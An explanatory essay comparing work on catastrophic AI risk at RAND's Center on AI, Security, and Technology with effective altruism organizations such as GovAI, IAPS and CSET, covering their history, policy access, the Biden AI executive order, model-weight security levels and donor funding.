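# Working on catastrophic AI risk at RAND or at an effective altruism organization

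## RAND, the effective altruism organizations and the choice between them

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI leads to harm on a very large scale, whether because someone uses it to engineer a pandemic or people lose control of it. Existential risk is the part that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future. Researchers who want to reduce these risks through public policy can work at an established think tank such as RAND, a nonprofit in Santa Monica, California, that has advised the US government since the 1940s. They can also work at a younger, smaller organization that came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most and has made AI risk one of its priorities. Some donors support both kinds of organization, and some researchers have worked at both.

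In 2026, a researcher could have applied to RAND or to an effective altruism organization for work on catastrophic AI risk without leaving Washington. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026), a job notice dated April 3, offered a renewable three-year appointment at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), at $110,900 to $183,300 a year, for research on the security of AI systems and its consequences for policy. Applicants needed a doctorate or several years of professional experience. The *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a three-month program with a $21,000 stipend and no degree requirement, in which each fellow carries out a project of their own choosing under a supervisor. Because the fellowship is a way into the field and the CAST post is a job, a person could well take both in turn. GovAI names RAND among the places where its staff, alumni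 and affiliates have worked.

### What RAND is and how it takes on work

The US Army Air Forces created Project RAND in 1946, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to keep the civilian scientists and engineers who had worked on the Second World War. According to RAND's *Our History*, its first assignment was to design a satellite within three weeks. On May 14, 1948, RAND separated from Douglas and became an independent nonprofit with a single client, the Air Force. In the 2023 interview *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, the podcaster Jordan Schneider put the staff at nearly 2,000. RAND's *Leadership* lists seven US research divisions, including one for health and one for education, employment and infrastructure. RAND has two more divisions abroad, in Europe and Australia.

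Four of RAND's seven US divisions run a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which a private organization operates under long-term contract to do research for the government. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* sets the terms. An FFRDC exists to meet a long-term need that an agency's own staff or ordinary contractors could not meet as well. It gets access to government data, including sensitive data, beyond what a normal contract would allow. In return, it must work in the public interest "with objectivity and independence" and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency. A sponsoring agreement can run for up to five years, and the agency can renew it after a review.

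RAND has one FFRDC for the Department of Homeland Security and three for the Pentagon. The Pentagon's three are Project AIR FORCE, which descends directly from the 1946 project; the Arroyo Center, which works for the Army; and the National Defense Research Institute, which serves the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the Navy, the Marine Corps and others.

At the Army's center, for example, a committee of Army leaders reviews the annual research plan and approves individual projects, according to RAND's *About Arroyo*. The Under Secretary of the Army and the Vice Chief of Staff co-chair the committee. Each project also has at least one sponsor, who must be a general or a member of the government's senior civilian service. The sponsor helps to formulate the project, provides access to data and monitors progress. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told Schneider how rights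 are divided with sponsors: "they own the question. We own the results." He added that perhaps a third of the time RAND persuades a sponsor that a different question would serve them better.

Outside the FFRDCs, researchers have more responsibility for finding funding. Each division sets a general agenda, and RAND expects researchers to propose projects within it and secure the money, which may come from agencies, foundations or individual donors. Research departments hire and mentor staff, while the divisions run the projects. People move between teams, so the leader of one project may be a junior member of the next.

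### Global and Emerging Risks and CAST

RAND does most of its work on catastrophic AI risk in Global and Emerging Risks (GER), a division that operates none of the four FFRDCs. GER studies AI, biological threats, climate and competition between the great powers. Jim Mitre led it until January 12, 2026, when RAND made him chief research officer, in charge of all its US research (RAND, 2026). On March 12, RAND appointed Matan Chorev to succeed him (RAND, 2026). Chorev had been GER's deputy director for a year and before that worked on the State Department's policy planning staff.

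Besides CAST, which Sella Nevo directs, RAND lists a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) within the division, as well as centers on China, American grand strategy and very long-range policy, and a forecasting initiative. GER as a whole therefore covers more than catastrophic risk, and a China specialist there may never work on it.

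CAST comes closest. RAND created it on October 1, 2025, by merging two earlier centers. The Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) had studied how technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as AI and biotechnology, change global competition and the threats that countries face. The Meselson Center had worked on reducing risks from biology and emerging technologies. CAST covers the protection of advanced AI systems from theft and attack, the misuse of AI in biology, computing power, the detection of new pathogens, and "mirror life", a possible form of life built from mirror-image molecules that could endanger people, animals and plants. RAND states that donors support much of this research and that much of it is "independently initiated". Researchers at CAST therefore often work on questions that no government sponsor helped choose, though they also work with clients.

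Published figures for the center's size differ. Longview's *Michael Aird*, a staff biography from the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, credits Aird, a former associate director of CAST, with helping it grow to more than 100 people. RAND's *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, a 2026 job notice, gives "about 75 full-time staff". RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident, Associate / Specialist* and *AI / Bio Research Project Manager for CAST (Term)*, also job notices, give "75+". The lower figure is more reliable because it comes from the employer and specifies full-time staff. The higher one may include part-time researchers from elsewhere in RAND and the center's fellows. The fellowship is open to candidates from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, according to RAND's *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*. At 75, CAST accounts for about 4 percent of RAND's staff.

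### Jason Matheny

Matheny has moved between the two worlds for most of his career. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile from his first summer in the job, begins with his work on HIV prevention in India. He was there when he learned that scientists had synthesized the polio virus in a test tube, and he started to read about biotechnology and risk. An email to Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, led to his move into national security. He also held a post at the University of Oxford.

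Matheny worked on detecting biological weapons at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for the US intelligence agencies. He also oversaw a forecasting experiment there with tens of thousands of participants, and he became IARPA's director in 2015. He then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and in 2021 joined the Biden White House to lead policy on technology and national security. In June 2022, RAND announced that he would become its sixth president on July 5 (RAND, 2022).

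His three priorities when he arrived were to make democracies more competitive, prevent technological disaster, and slow what RAND calls Truth Decay, the shrinking role of facts in public life. On technology, he said that anyone could synthesize a new virus for $100,000, while a vaccine cost more than $1 billion to develop, and that nobody knew how to close the gap. Asked to look further ahead, he hoped that history would remember him for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". The number is self-deprecating, but effective altruists share the aim.

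RAND's program is broader than that remark suggests. In the same profile, Matheny also lists China's military plans, health costs, aging and the Americans the economy has left behind. RAND's structure did change under him. In 2026, RAND described TASP and the Meselson Center as less than three years old, so both opened after he took over.

### What counts as an EA organization

An EA organization is a research body founded by people from the effective altruism movement, funded mainly by the movement's donors, and devoted to the problems the movement ranks highest. The most important donor for this section is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and draws mainly on the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. An organization that meets one of these three criteria usually meets the others. The table applies the criteria to GovAI, CSET, CAST and the Institute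 for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank with staff in Washington, San Francisco and Britain.

| | Founders from the movement | Money mainly from its donors | Devoted to its top-ranked problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| IAPS | Yes | Very likely | Yes |
| CSET | Debatable | In its early years | Partly |
| CAST | No | Probably | Largely |

IAPS is the clearest case. Rethink Priorities announced in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* that it had created IAPS. Rethink Priorities, which Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded, also works on animal welfare and global health, two of the movement's other causes. It acted as fiscal sponsor, meaning it lent IAPS its legal status, and IAPS answered to its board. Open Philanthropy made a grant for salaries and running costs. In its own *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, IAPS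 says its purpose is to reduce risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI. It later described its work, in *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, as "at the intersection of AI policy and national security", a description that would fit CAST nearly as well.

GovAI's origins are more mixed. GovAI traces itself to a group at Yale in 2016 under Allan Dafoe, which became an academic center at Oxford in 2018 and an independent nonprofit in 2021. *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, instead dates it to 2018, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk. GovAI's links to effective altruism are clearer from the Oxford years than from the Yale group. When it became independent, it shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and for a time it operated under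 Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's central projects. In that period GovAI reported that most of its funding so far had come from Open Philanthropy. Its mission, to help decision-makers "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI", fits the movement's priorities.

Judged by its funding, CSET was an effective altruism organization at least at the start, when Open Philanthropy gave Matheny money and what Schneider called "a lot of latitude". Whether its founder belongs to the movement depends on what counts as membership. Matheny cares about extinction risk and has said so in public, but he came to CSET after leading an intelligence research agency, and he built it inside a large university whose infrastructure it uses. CSET's purpose partly overlaps with the movement's. It works on the risks of AI and other emerging technologies in general, and the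 publication that RAND's profile presents as typical is about disinformation campaigns, which few effective altruists would make their top priority.

CAST does not meet the founder criterion, because RAND set it up and RAND is decades older than the movement. Its funding looks much more like GovAI's. GER thanks Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures (the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna), Longview, Founders Pledge, Effektiv Spenden and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who all regularly support EA causes. It also thanks others who are not regular EA supporters, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, and it doesn't list amounts, so we can only say that CAST probably meets the funding criterion. CAST works on engineered pandemics and the security of advanced AI, which are near the top of the movement's agenda, but also on finding electricity for American data centers, which is not.

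The difference between the two kinds of employer is one of degree, and the movement treats it that way. In August 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed an operations post at CAST under "direct high impact on an important cause", next to vacancies at 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service. Aird has worked for both kinds of employer. He was a scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, co-founded IAPS, became an affiliate of GovAI, joined TASP or Meselson in its first months and rose to associate director of CAST. He now leads AI grantmaking at Longview, one of GER's donors.

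CAST researchers and GovAI fellows still work in different kinds of institution. RAND is a federal contractor with classified projects, four FFRDCs and researchers who study subjects such as Medicare and Army recruiting, while GovAI works only on AI.

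## Credibility and access to policymakers

Credibility is an audience's readiness to believe a finding because of who published it, and it is the usual reason for choosing RAND over an EA organization. It differs from policy access, which is the ability to put work in front of people who can act on it, and from influence, which means changing their decisions. A person can have some of these without the others. For example, a senator may listen to a witness, believe the testimony and still vote as before, and an official may adopt a good idea from someone with no reputation.

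The argument for RAND has four premises:

1. Officials trust institutions they have known for a long time.
2. That trust extends to a new unit inside such an institution.
3. Work that officials trust changes what they decide.
4. An EA organization could not get the same hearing.

Officials trust RAND in its traditional fields. Agencies have renewed its contracts for decades and give its FFRDCs data that ordinary contractors do not see. But GER runs none of those centers, and CAST began only in 2025. A general who relies on RAND for studies of Army recruiting may have no opinion of its work on engineered pandemics.

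### A RAND researcher in the Senate

On September 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, testified to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. In his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he said that existing AI models could help nonstate actors carry out biological attacks, and he proposed six measures in response. He introduced himself by citing RAND's 75 years of research and its four federally funded research and development centers, though according to a footnote, the opinions were his alone. Senator Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that the testimony of Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

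RAND's name probably helped Alstott get the senators' attention, but so did his experience in government. He had worked on technology at the White House, in both the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, and before that had managed research programs at IARPA. A researcher with that career would get meetings with policymakers while working for almost any employer. Someone who joins CAST straight from a doctorate has the benefit of RAND's name but lacks Alstott's contacts.

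Alstott had also reached Congress without RAND's formal backing. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that in April 2023 he emailed members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations, a proposal for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties and that it was "not a RAND report," and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final. The staffers therefore had a proposal that had not gone through the review behind a RAND publication, though they may have trusted it because Alstott worked at RAND.

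Sella Nevo, CAST's director, believes the trust carries over. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), he describes CAST as technically well informed and as having "credibility with the national security community". Nevo is not a neutral judge, but the White House turned to RAND's AI researchers in 2023.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023, six weeks after Alstott's testimony. Section 4, on safety and security, relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose reporting requirements on AI companies (Federal Register, 2023).

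The duties applied to companies developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models", roughly meaning large general-purpose models that could endanger security. Each company had to tell the government about its training runs and how it protected them. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine what a model does), how it guarded them against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behavior. Until the government had written its own testing guidance, those results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

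Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duties covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power if it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast enough internal connections. At that speed, which no cluster reaches in practice, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about twelve days. Alstott had told the Senate that 10²⁶ was several times more than anyone had used for an AI system before, so the general threshold was aimed at future models.

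The figure of 10²⁶ also appears in Alstott's testimony and is the most specific match between the two documents.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order |
|---|---|
| Operators of large clusters report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations | Owners report clusters. Commerce proposes rules on identifying foreign customers. No security requirement |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations keep them secure | Developers above 10²⁶ report what security they have. No minimum standard |
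| Independent assessors review these models, and the government could hold back unsafe ones | Developers report results of red-team tests. No power to stop a release |
| Companies and agencies get a safe harbor for sharing safety problems | No safe harbor |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and devices verify their customers | The government writes a framework to encourage customer screening |
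| Suppliers must screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The framework encourages screening. Federally funded life scientists must use suppliers that follow it |

Alstott gave a cluster of more than 10,000 advanced chips as an example of a large one. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the order's threshold only if each chip performed 10¹⁶ operations a second, which Nvidia's best chips of 2023 could not do. So the order required reporting only for clusters larger than his example.

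Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, saw a much closer match, writing in a letter to Matheny dated September 13, 2024, that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). That is too strong, because only five of the six subjects appear in section 4, and the order mostly relied on reports and encouragement where Alstott had asked for requirements. The independent assessments he proposed, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, would have given the government a say over whether a company could release a model, while the order only gave it information.

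Accounts of RAND's role differ, and similar content does not prove that RAND wrote any of the order. According to Cruz's letter, Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and that a RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. In September 2025, a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, 2025).

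These accounts mostly differ in emphasis. Matheny could have stayed out of the drafting while his staff sent text to the White House, and "technical expertise" can include draft language. In all of the accounts, RAND contributed before Biden signed, and in RAND's version policymakers asked it to, which is good evidence of credibility. RAND probably had some influence on section 4, but it is harder to say how much, because White House staff may have had the same ideas from other sources, including Alstott's and Matheny's time there.

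### What the access achieved and what it cost

The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Fortune (2025) reported that his administration said Biden had "established unnecessarily burdensome requirements" for AI companies. In an April 2024 paper that Cruz quotes, RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn the order and recommended that Congress consider something more permanent.

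Some of the ideas returned in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration, concerned about national security, was turning toward oversight policies it had rejected. On June 2, the administration issued Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the order "light-touch" in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* and said the administration had briefly considered licensing. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the order resemble tasks in Biden's, though oversight of the models is voluntary. RAND's drafting in 2023 probably deserves little credit for this change, since the growing ability of AI models to carry out cyberattacks seems to have done more to change officials' minds.

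RAND's work on Biden's order also exposed it to political attack. Cruz demanded the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised the government about it, and a list of federal grants and contracts relating to AI or misinformation. He tied the order to what he called the administration's "censorship agenda" and cited RAND's contracts with the Department of Homeland Security for research on misinformation. He was using RAND's long record of government work, normally the source of its credibility, against it. Cruz also listed RAND's links to AI companies and to Open Philanthropy, which had given it more than $15 million the year before.

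A year later, an unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox News that Matheny had been "very deliberate about inserting personnel" who shared his fears about AI into government and its contractors. RAND's spokesperson answered that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approaches AI, and pointed to RAND's work on parts of Trump's own AI plan, including secure data centers and energy. Researchers whose main concern is human extinction can work on the subject at RAND, but RAND may describe their work in other terms to a hostile administration.

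Other critics objected to the priorities that this access promoted. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that the focus on existential danger would produce "fundamentally inappropriate" policies, because it drew lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and other present harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that Congress might pay attention to AI only once. RAND replied that analysts can and should study catastrophic risks alongside other effects. Biden's order gives RAND some support, since section 4 also covers fake images and audio. The objection applies more strongly to Congress, because bills, unlike executive orders, need floor time.

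RAND kept at least some of its access. In July 2026, Nevo said that CAST had given the US government and leading AI companies recommendations for building data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable states.

### Security levels for model weights

Someone who steals a company's model weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) set out what it would take to prevent such theft. One co-author, Dan Lahav, runs the security company Irregular, which summarizes the method on a page of the same title. The team identified 38 distinct ways to attack a system and estimated how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. They also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each with preliminary benchmarks.

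Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker a system should be able to stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic professionals, SL3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and SL4 the routine operations of leading states. SL5 is much harder to achieve. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which takes the term from RAND, describes it as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions.

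In its introduction to the 2026 interview with Nevo, RAND states that his work set a standard "now used in many frontier AI labs". "Many" is RAND's own description of its success, but at least one major lab, Google DeepMind, does use the standard. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains its protocols for severe risks from its models, and version 3.1 is dated April 17. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that version, reports that the company raised its security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. A lab that refers to the scale may still be far from the top of it, as Google DeepMind's level for misuse is three steps below SL5.

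Even so, this is probably a better example of lasting influence than the executive order, because a company can keep using a security scale whoever is president. RAND continued the work in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which applies the approach to the know-how behind AI systems and identifies 44 ways to steal it. That know-how is harder to protect than model weights, since an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

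It is less clear how much RAND's name contributed. Security engineers can check a list of attacks for themselves, so the report would have been useful to them even if another organization had published it. The name may have mattered more for getting companies and security experts to take part, and for giving competing labs a scale that none of them owned.

### Lending people to the government

Research organizations can also gain access by sending people into government. In a 2017 speech that Fox News quotes, Matheny recommended this to effective altruists. He told them there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions", that even fairly junior officials could have great influence, and that people could also exert influence from outside, through contractors and think tanks.

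One route to policymakers is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities, nonprofits and some other bodies lend staff to the government. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) explains that the outside employer can keep paying them. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on documents from a freedom of information request, reports that Matheny used the law while he was at the White House between March 2021 and June 2022. He brought in Ben Buchanan, who directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, the center Matheny had founded. Buchanan helped develop the administration's AI policy and had a major part in its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

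Critics see a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's money at the time. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. Cruz wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that such appointments raised "reasonable concerns" about AI fellows shaping policy for their organizations' funders. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024), he noted that agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office.

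Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule and that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same authority to hire AI experts. In his favor, the documents show that the government reimbursed Georgetown University, CSET's home, every month for the salary and benefits it kept paying him, so taxpayers ultimately funded his work, not CSET's donors. The Examiner also acknowledges that donors often choose people who already agree with them. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, since the public learned the details of the arrangement years later through a records request.

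This case is interesting for someone choosing an employer because CSET was so new, having opened only in 2019. But it had Georgetown's name behind it, and Buchanan also had a personal connection, because his former director was doing the hiring.

### Access without an old name

CSET reached Congress as well as the White House. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, and Gregory Allen of CSIS as witnesses on Alstott's panel in September 2023. CSET was four years old and depended on the movement's largest donor, yet it testified alongside RAND.

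The Horizon Institute for Public Service was even newer. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy effectively created it in 2022 to place technology fellows in government and think tanks. By October 2023, three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow on AI or biosecurity in their office. Other current and former fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow full-time. RAND also hosted Horizon fellows.

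Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or choose which congressional offices fellows joined. A fellow in a senator's office is very close to decisions but works for the senator, and usually cannot publish findings or set the agenda as a think tank researcher can. Horizon's success is therefore better evidence of access than of credibility.

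METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has had influence through its ideas. In 2023, it introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy, in which a developer commits to how it will handle severe risks. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. RAND's security levels appear in Google DeepMind's policy. METR and CAST have since worked together on evaluating the risks of advanced models.

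Some EA organizations can get a hearing from policymakers. But RAND may make it easier for a researcher without personal contacts to receive a request for technical help from the White House, or to speak to military and intelligence officials. Horizon's placements and METR's work with companies don't provide quite the same access.

The EA label may now be a bigger handicap than a short history. Roytburg (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a supposed $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. Fox News had made similar charges against Matheny two months earlier, so RAND's age and government contracts do not protect it from the association. But they do give RAND other work to point to, as its spokesperson did. An organization that works only on AI risk cannot respond that way. Horizon,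 at least, was still recruiting in 2026, when it announced a new fellowship for people who wanted to work on AI security in the government (*Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, 2026).

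## Independence from governments, donors and employers

Researchers are independent if no funder, client or employer can stop them from choosing their questions, reaching unwelcome findings or publishing them. A researcher can have some of these freedoms without the others. An analyst in RAND's Army center may study a question that a general helped to write and still report that the general's program is failing. A fellow at an EA organization may choose any question but know that one donor pays most of the salaries. The table shows who can limit each freedom.

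| | Government project at RAND | Donor-funded project at CAST | Project at an EA organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The sponsor, though RAND can suggest another | CAST's leaders, and Matheny when he allocates a gift | The organization's leaders, within what donors will fund |
| Reaching an unwelcome finding | RAND's reviewers; a sponsor who may not renew | RAND's reviewers; donors who may not renew | Managers; a main donor who may not renew |
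| Publishing or campaigning | The sponsor's security review, RAND's nonpartisanship, charity law | RAND's nonpartisanship, charity law | Charity law |

Every funder can decline to renew its funding. This can influence research even if the funder never edits a draft, because a researcher who will need the money next year may avoid a subject without being asked. The strength of that pressure depends largely on how many other funders the organization has.

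### RAND's accounts for fiscal 2025

RAND earned $426.2 million from contracts and grants in the year to September 30, 2025, almost the same as the year before, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Federal agencies supplied 92 percent of the US portion of this revenue, up from 89 percent. RAND therefore depends heavily on the federal government, although the money comes from many agencies with separate budgets.

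Contributions (gifts) nearly tripled, from $32.7 million to $96.7 million, and rose from about 7 percent to 18 percent of contracts, grants and contributions combined. Some of that money had not arrived yet, because RAND counts an unconditional promise as revenue in the year the donor makes it. Its outstanding promises grew by $23 million, to $49.5 million. The 18 percent excludes some private money, because RAND records certain foundation grants under contracts and grants.

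One donor, whom RAND does not name, owed about 68 percent, or roughly $35 million, of the money that donors had promised but not yet paid at the end of the year. This is not the donor's share of all the gifts RAND received. It is also unclear whether the donor cares about AI. Funds that donors had reserved for GER more than doubled, to $18.6 million, but those for RAND's general support grew by a larger amount, from $18.4 million to $42.2 million.

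RAND also has $355 million in long-term investments, and its board controls $210 million of that. The board's money has the fewest restrictions, but there isn't much of it to spend. RAND drew $10.7 million from it in fiscal 2025, about 2 percent of its expenses.

A new administration can end research it dislikes without disputing the findings. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists a work order for RAND to study how climate change affects critical national functions, under one of President Biden's executive orders. The government terminated all or part of the work order in February 2025, weeks after Biden left office and more than a year before its potential end date.

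In October 2025, RAND laid off 192 people, about a tenth of its staff if it still had the nearly 2,000 employees it had in 2023. *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* (Casuso, 2025) reported that 73 of them worked in Santa Monica, where RAND had some 800 employees. They included policy analysts, policy researchers, social scientists and engineers. RAND's spokesman, Jeremy Rawitch, called the layoffs a "difficult but necessary decision" that meant "returning to staffing levels of a few years ago", and said that work for clients would continue without interruption. Casuso reported no further explanation from him.

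### Gifts from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, started giving to RAND nine months after Matheny became RAND's president. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, list eight gifts to RAND up to May 2025.

| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
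| 2023 (probably) | $14 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, research, RAND's graduate school and a China center |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training and the research fund |
| July 2024 (probably) | $5 million | Emerging technology |
| August 2024 | $6 million | TASP, one of CAST's two predecessors |
| August 2024 | $3.4 million | A forecasting platform |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same uses as in October 2023 |

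These gifts add up to $49.4 million. Some are easy to count twice because the donors reused titles and descriptions. For example, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes the April 2023 gift, which Open Philanthropy also lists on its own site. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* describes a separate gift made a year later for the same purposes.

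The biosecurity gift is harder to date. Open Philanthropy lists the gift as $14 million, but tax filings show a payment of $10 million in 2023 and none of $14 million. RAND probably received $10 million first and the rest later.

Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which compiles those filings, puts Good Ventures' payments to RAND at $39.3 million over 2023 and 2024. That is less than the $46.9 million in gifts announced by then, presumably because RAND received some in installments. The payments make up nearly four-fifths of the foundation money that Grantable records for RAND between 2020 and 2024, but only about 4 percent a year of RAND's total revenue.

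These gifts explain very little of the jump in contributions in fiscal 2025, because only the last one, for $2.5 million, falls in that year. Other donors to AI work may explain more of it. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million that October for Canary, a joint project with RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million was for METR, and much of the rest presumably went to RAND. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* also lists $1 million from Jaan Tallinn for TASP in 2025.

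### What Matheny's discretion means

Open Philanthropy gave all this money for Matheny to spend at his discretion, so formally RAND does not have to produce any particular study for the donor, and researchers paid from the money report to RAND's managers. A government sponsor, by contrast, gets an answer to a question it has agreed with RAND.

Matheny seems to have used this freedom. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, he put some of the October 2023 gift into RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies, even though the donor classed the gift under risks from advanced AI. He divided the money described in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* the same way.

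But the donor sometimes had a good idea of where its money would go. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* says the gift was for building a forecasting platform, and a member of Open Philanthropy's forecasting team recommended it. Open Philanthropy's AI governance team recommended the $6 million gift described in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. Matheny may have been free to refuse these uses, but he and the donor had probably discussed them.

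The arrangement also relies on Matheny. When Open Philanthropy made the first gift, it said his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House had impressed it. If he left, the donor might not trust his successor with the same freedom. A researcher at CAST should therefore ask how much of a position's funding is already committed, and for how long.

### How much the EA organizations depend on the same donor

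CSET received $17.9 million from Good Ventures in 2023, according to Grantable, slightly more than the combined total of the two AI gifts RAND received that year. Good Ventures lists a $2.5 million grant to GovAI in October 2024 as general support, which lets GovAI choose its projects. Good Ventures was also GovAI's main funder in its early years, and it supported IAPS.

If Coefficient Giving stopped paying, RAND as a whole could absorb the loss, while GovAI and IAPS would probably have to find another large donor quickly or shrink. CSET, which is part of Georgetown, falls in between. CAST's position is closer to GovAI's than one would expect from RAND's total revenue, because federal contracts do not pay for research that CAST starts on its own. But unlike GovAI's staff, CAST's staff may be able to move to government projects elsewhere in RAND.

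The donors also have a financial interest in AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding depended on two AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could reduce their giving to RAND and to the EA organizations at the same time. One person Chen consulted saw at least a 10 percent chance that the leading labs would lose most of their value within two years.

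This exposure also creates a conflict of interest, because the strict limits a researcher recommends for AI companies might make the donors poorer. The donors have still paid for a good deal of work that argues for such limits, including work by RAND.

### Do donors steer the findings?

Critics usually accuse these donors of exaggerating catastrophic risk. In December 2023, the press report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* described unease, including inside RAND, about Open Philanthropy's gifts. According to the article, many AI and biosecurity researchers thought that effective altruists overemphasized catastrophic risks for which there was little evidence. Some suspected the movement of helping the leading AI companies by hurting their competitors or distracting regulators. The article gives no example of a donor changing a RAND finding.

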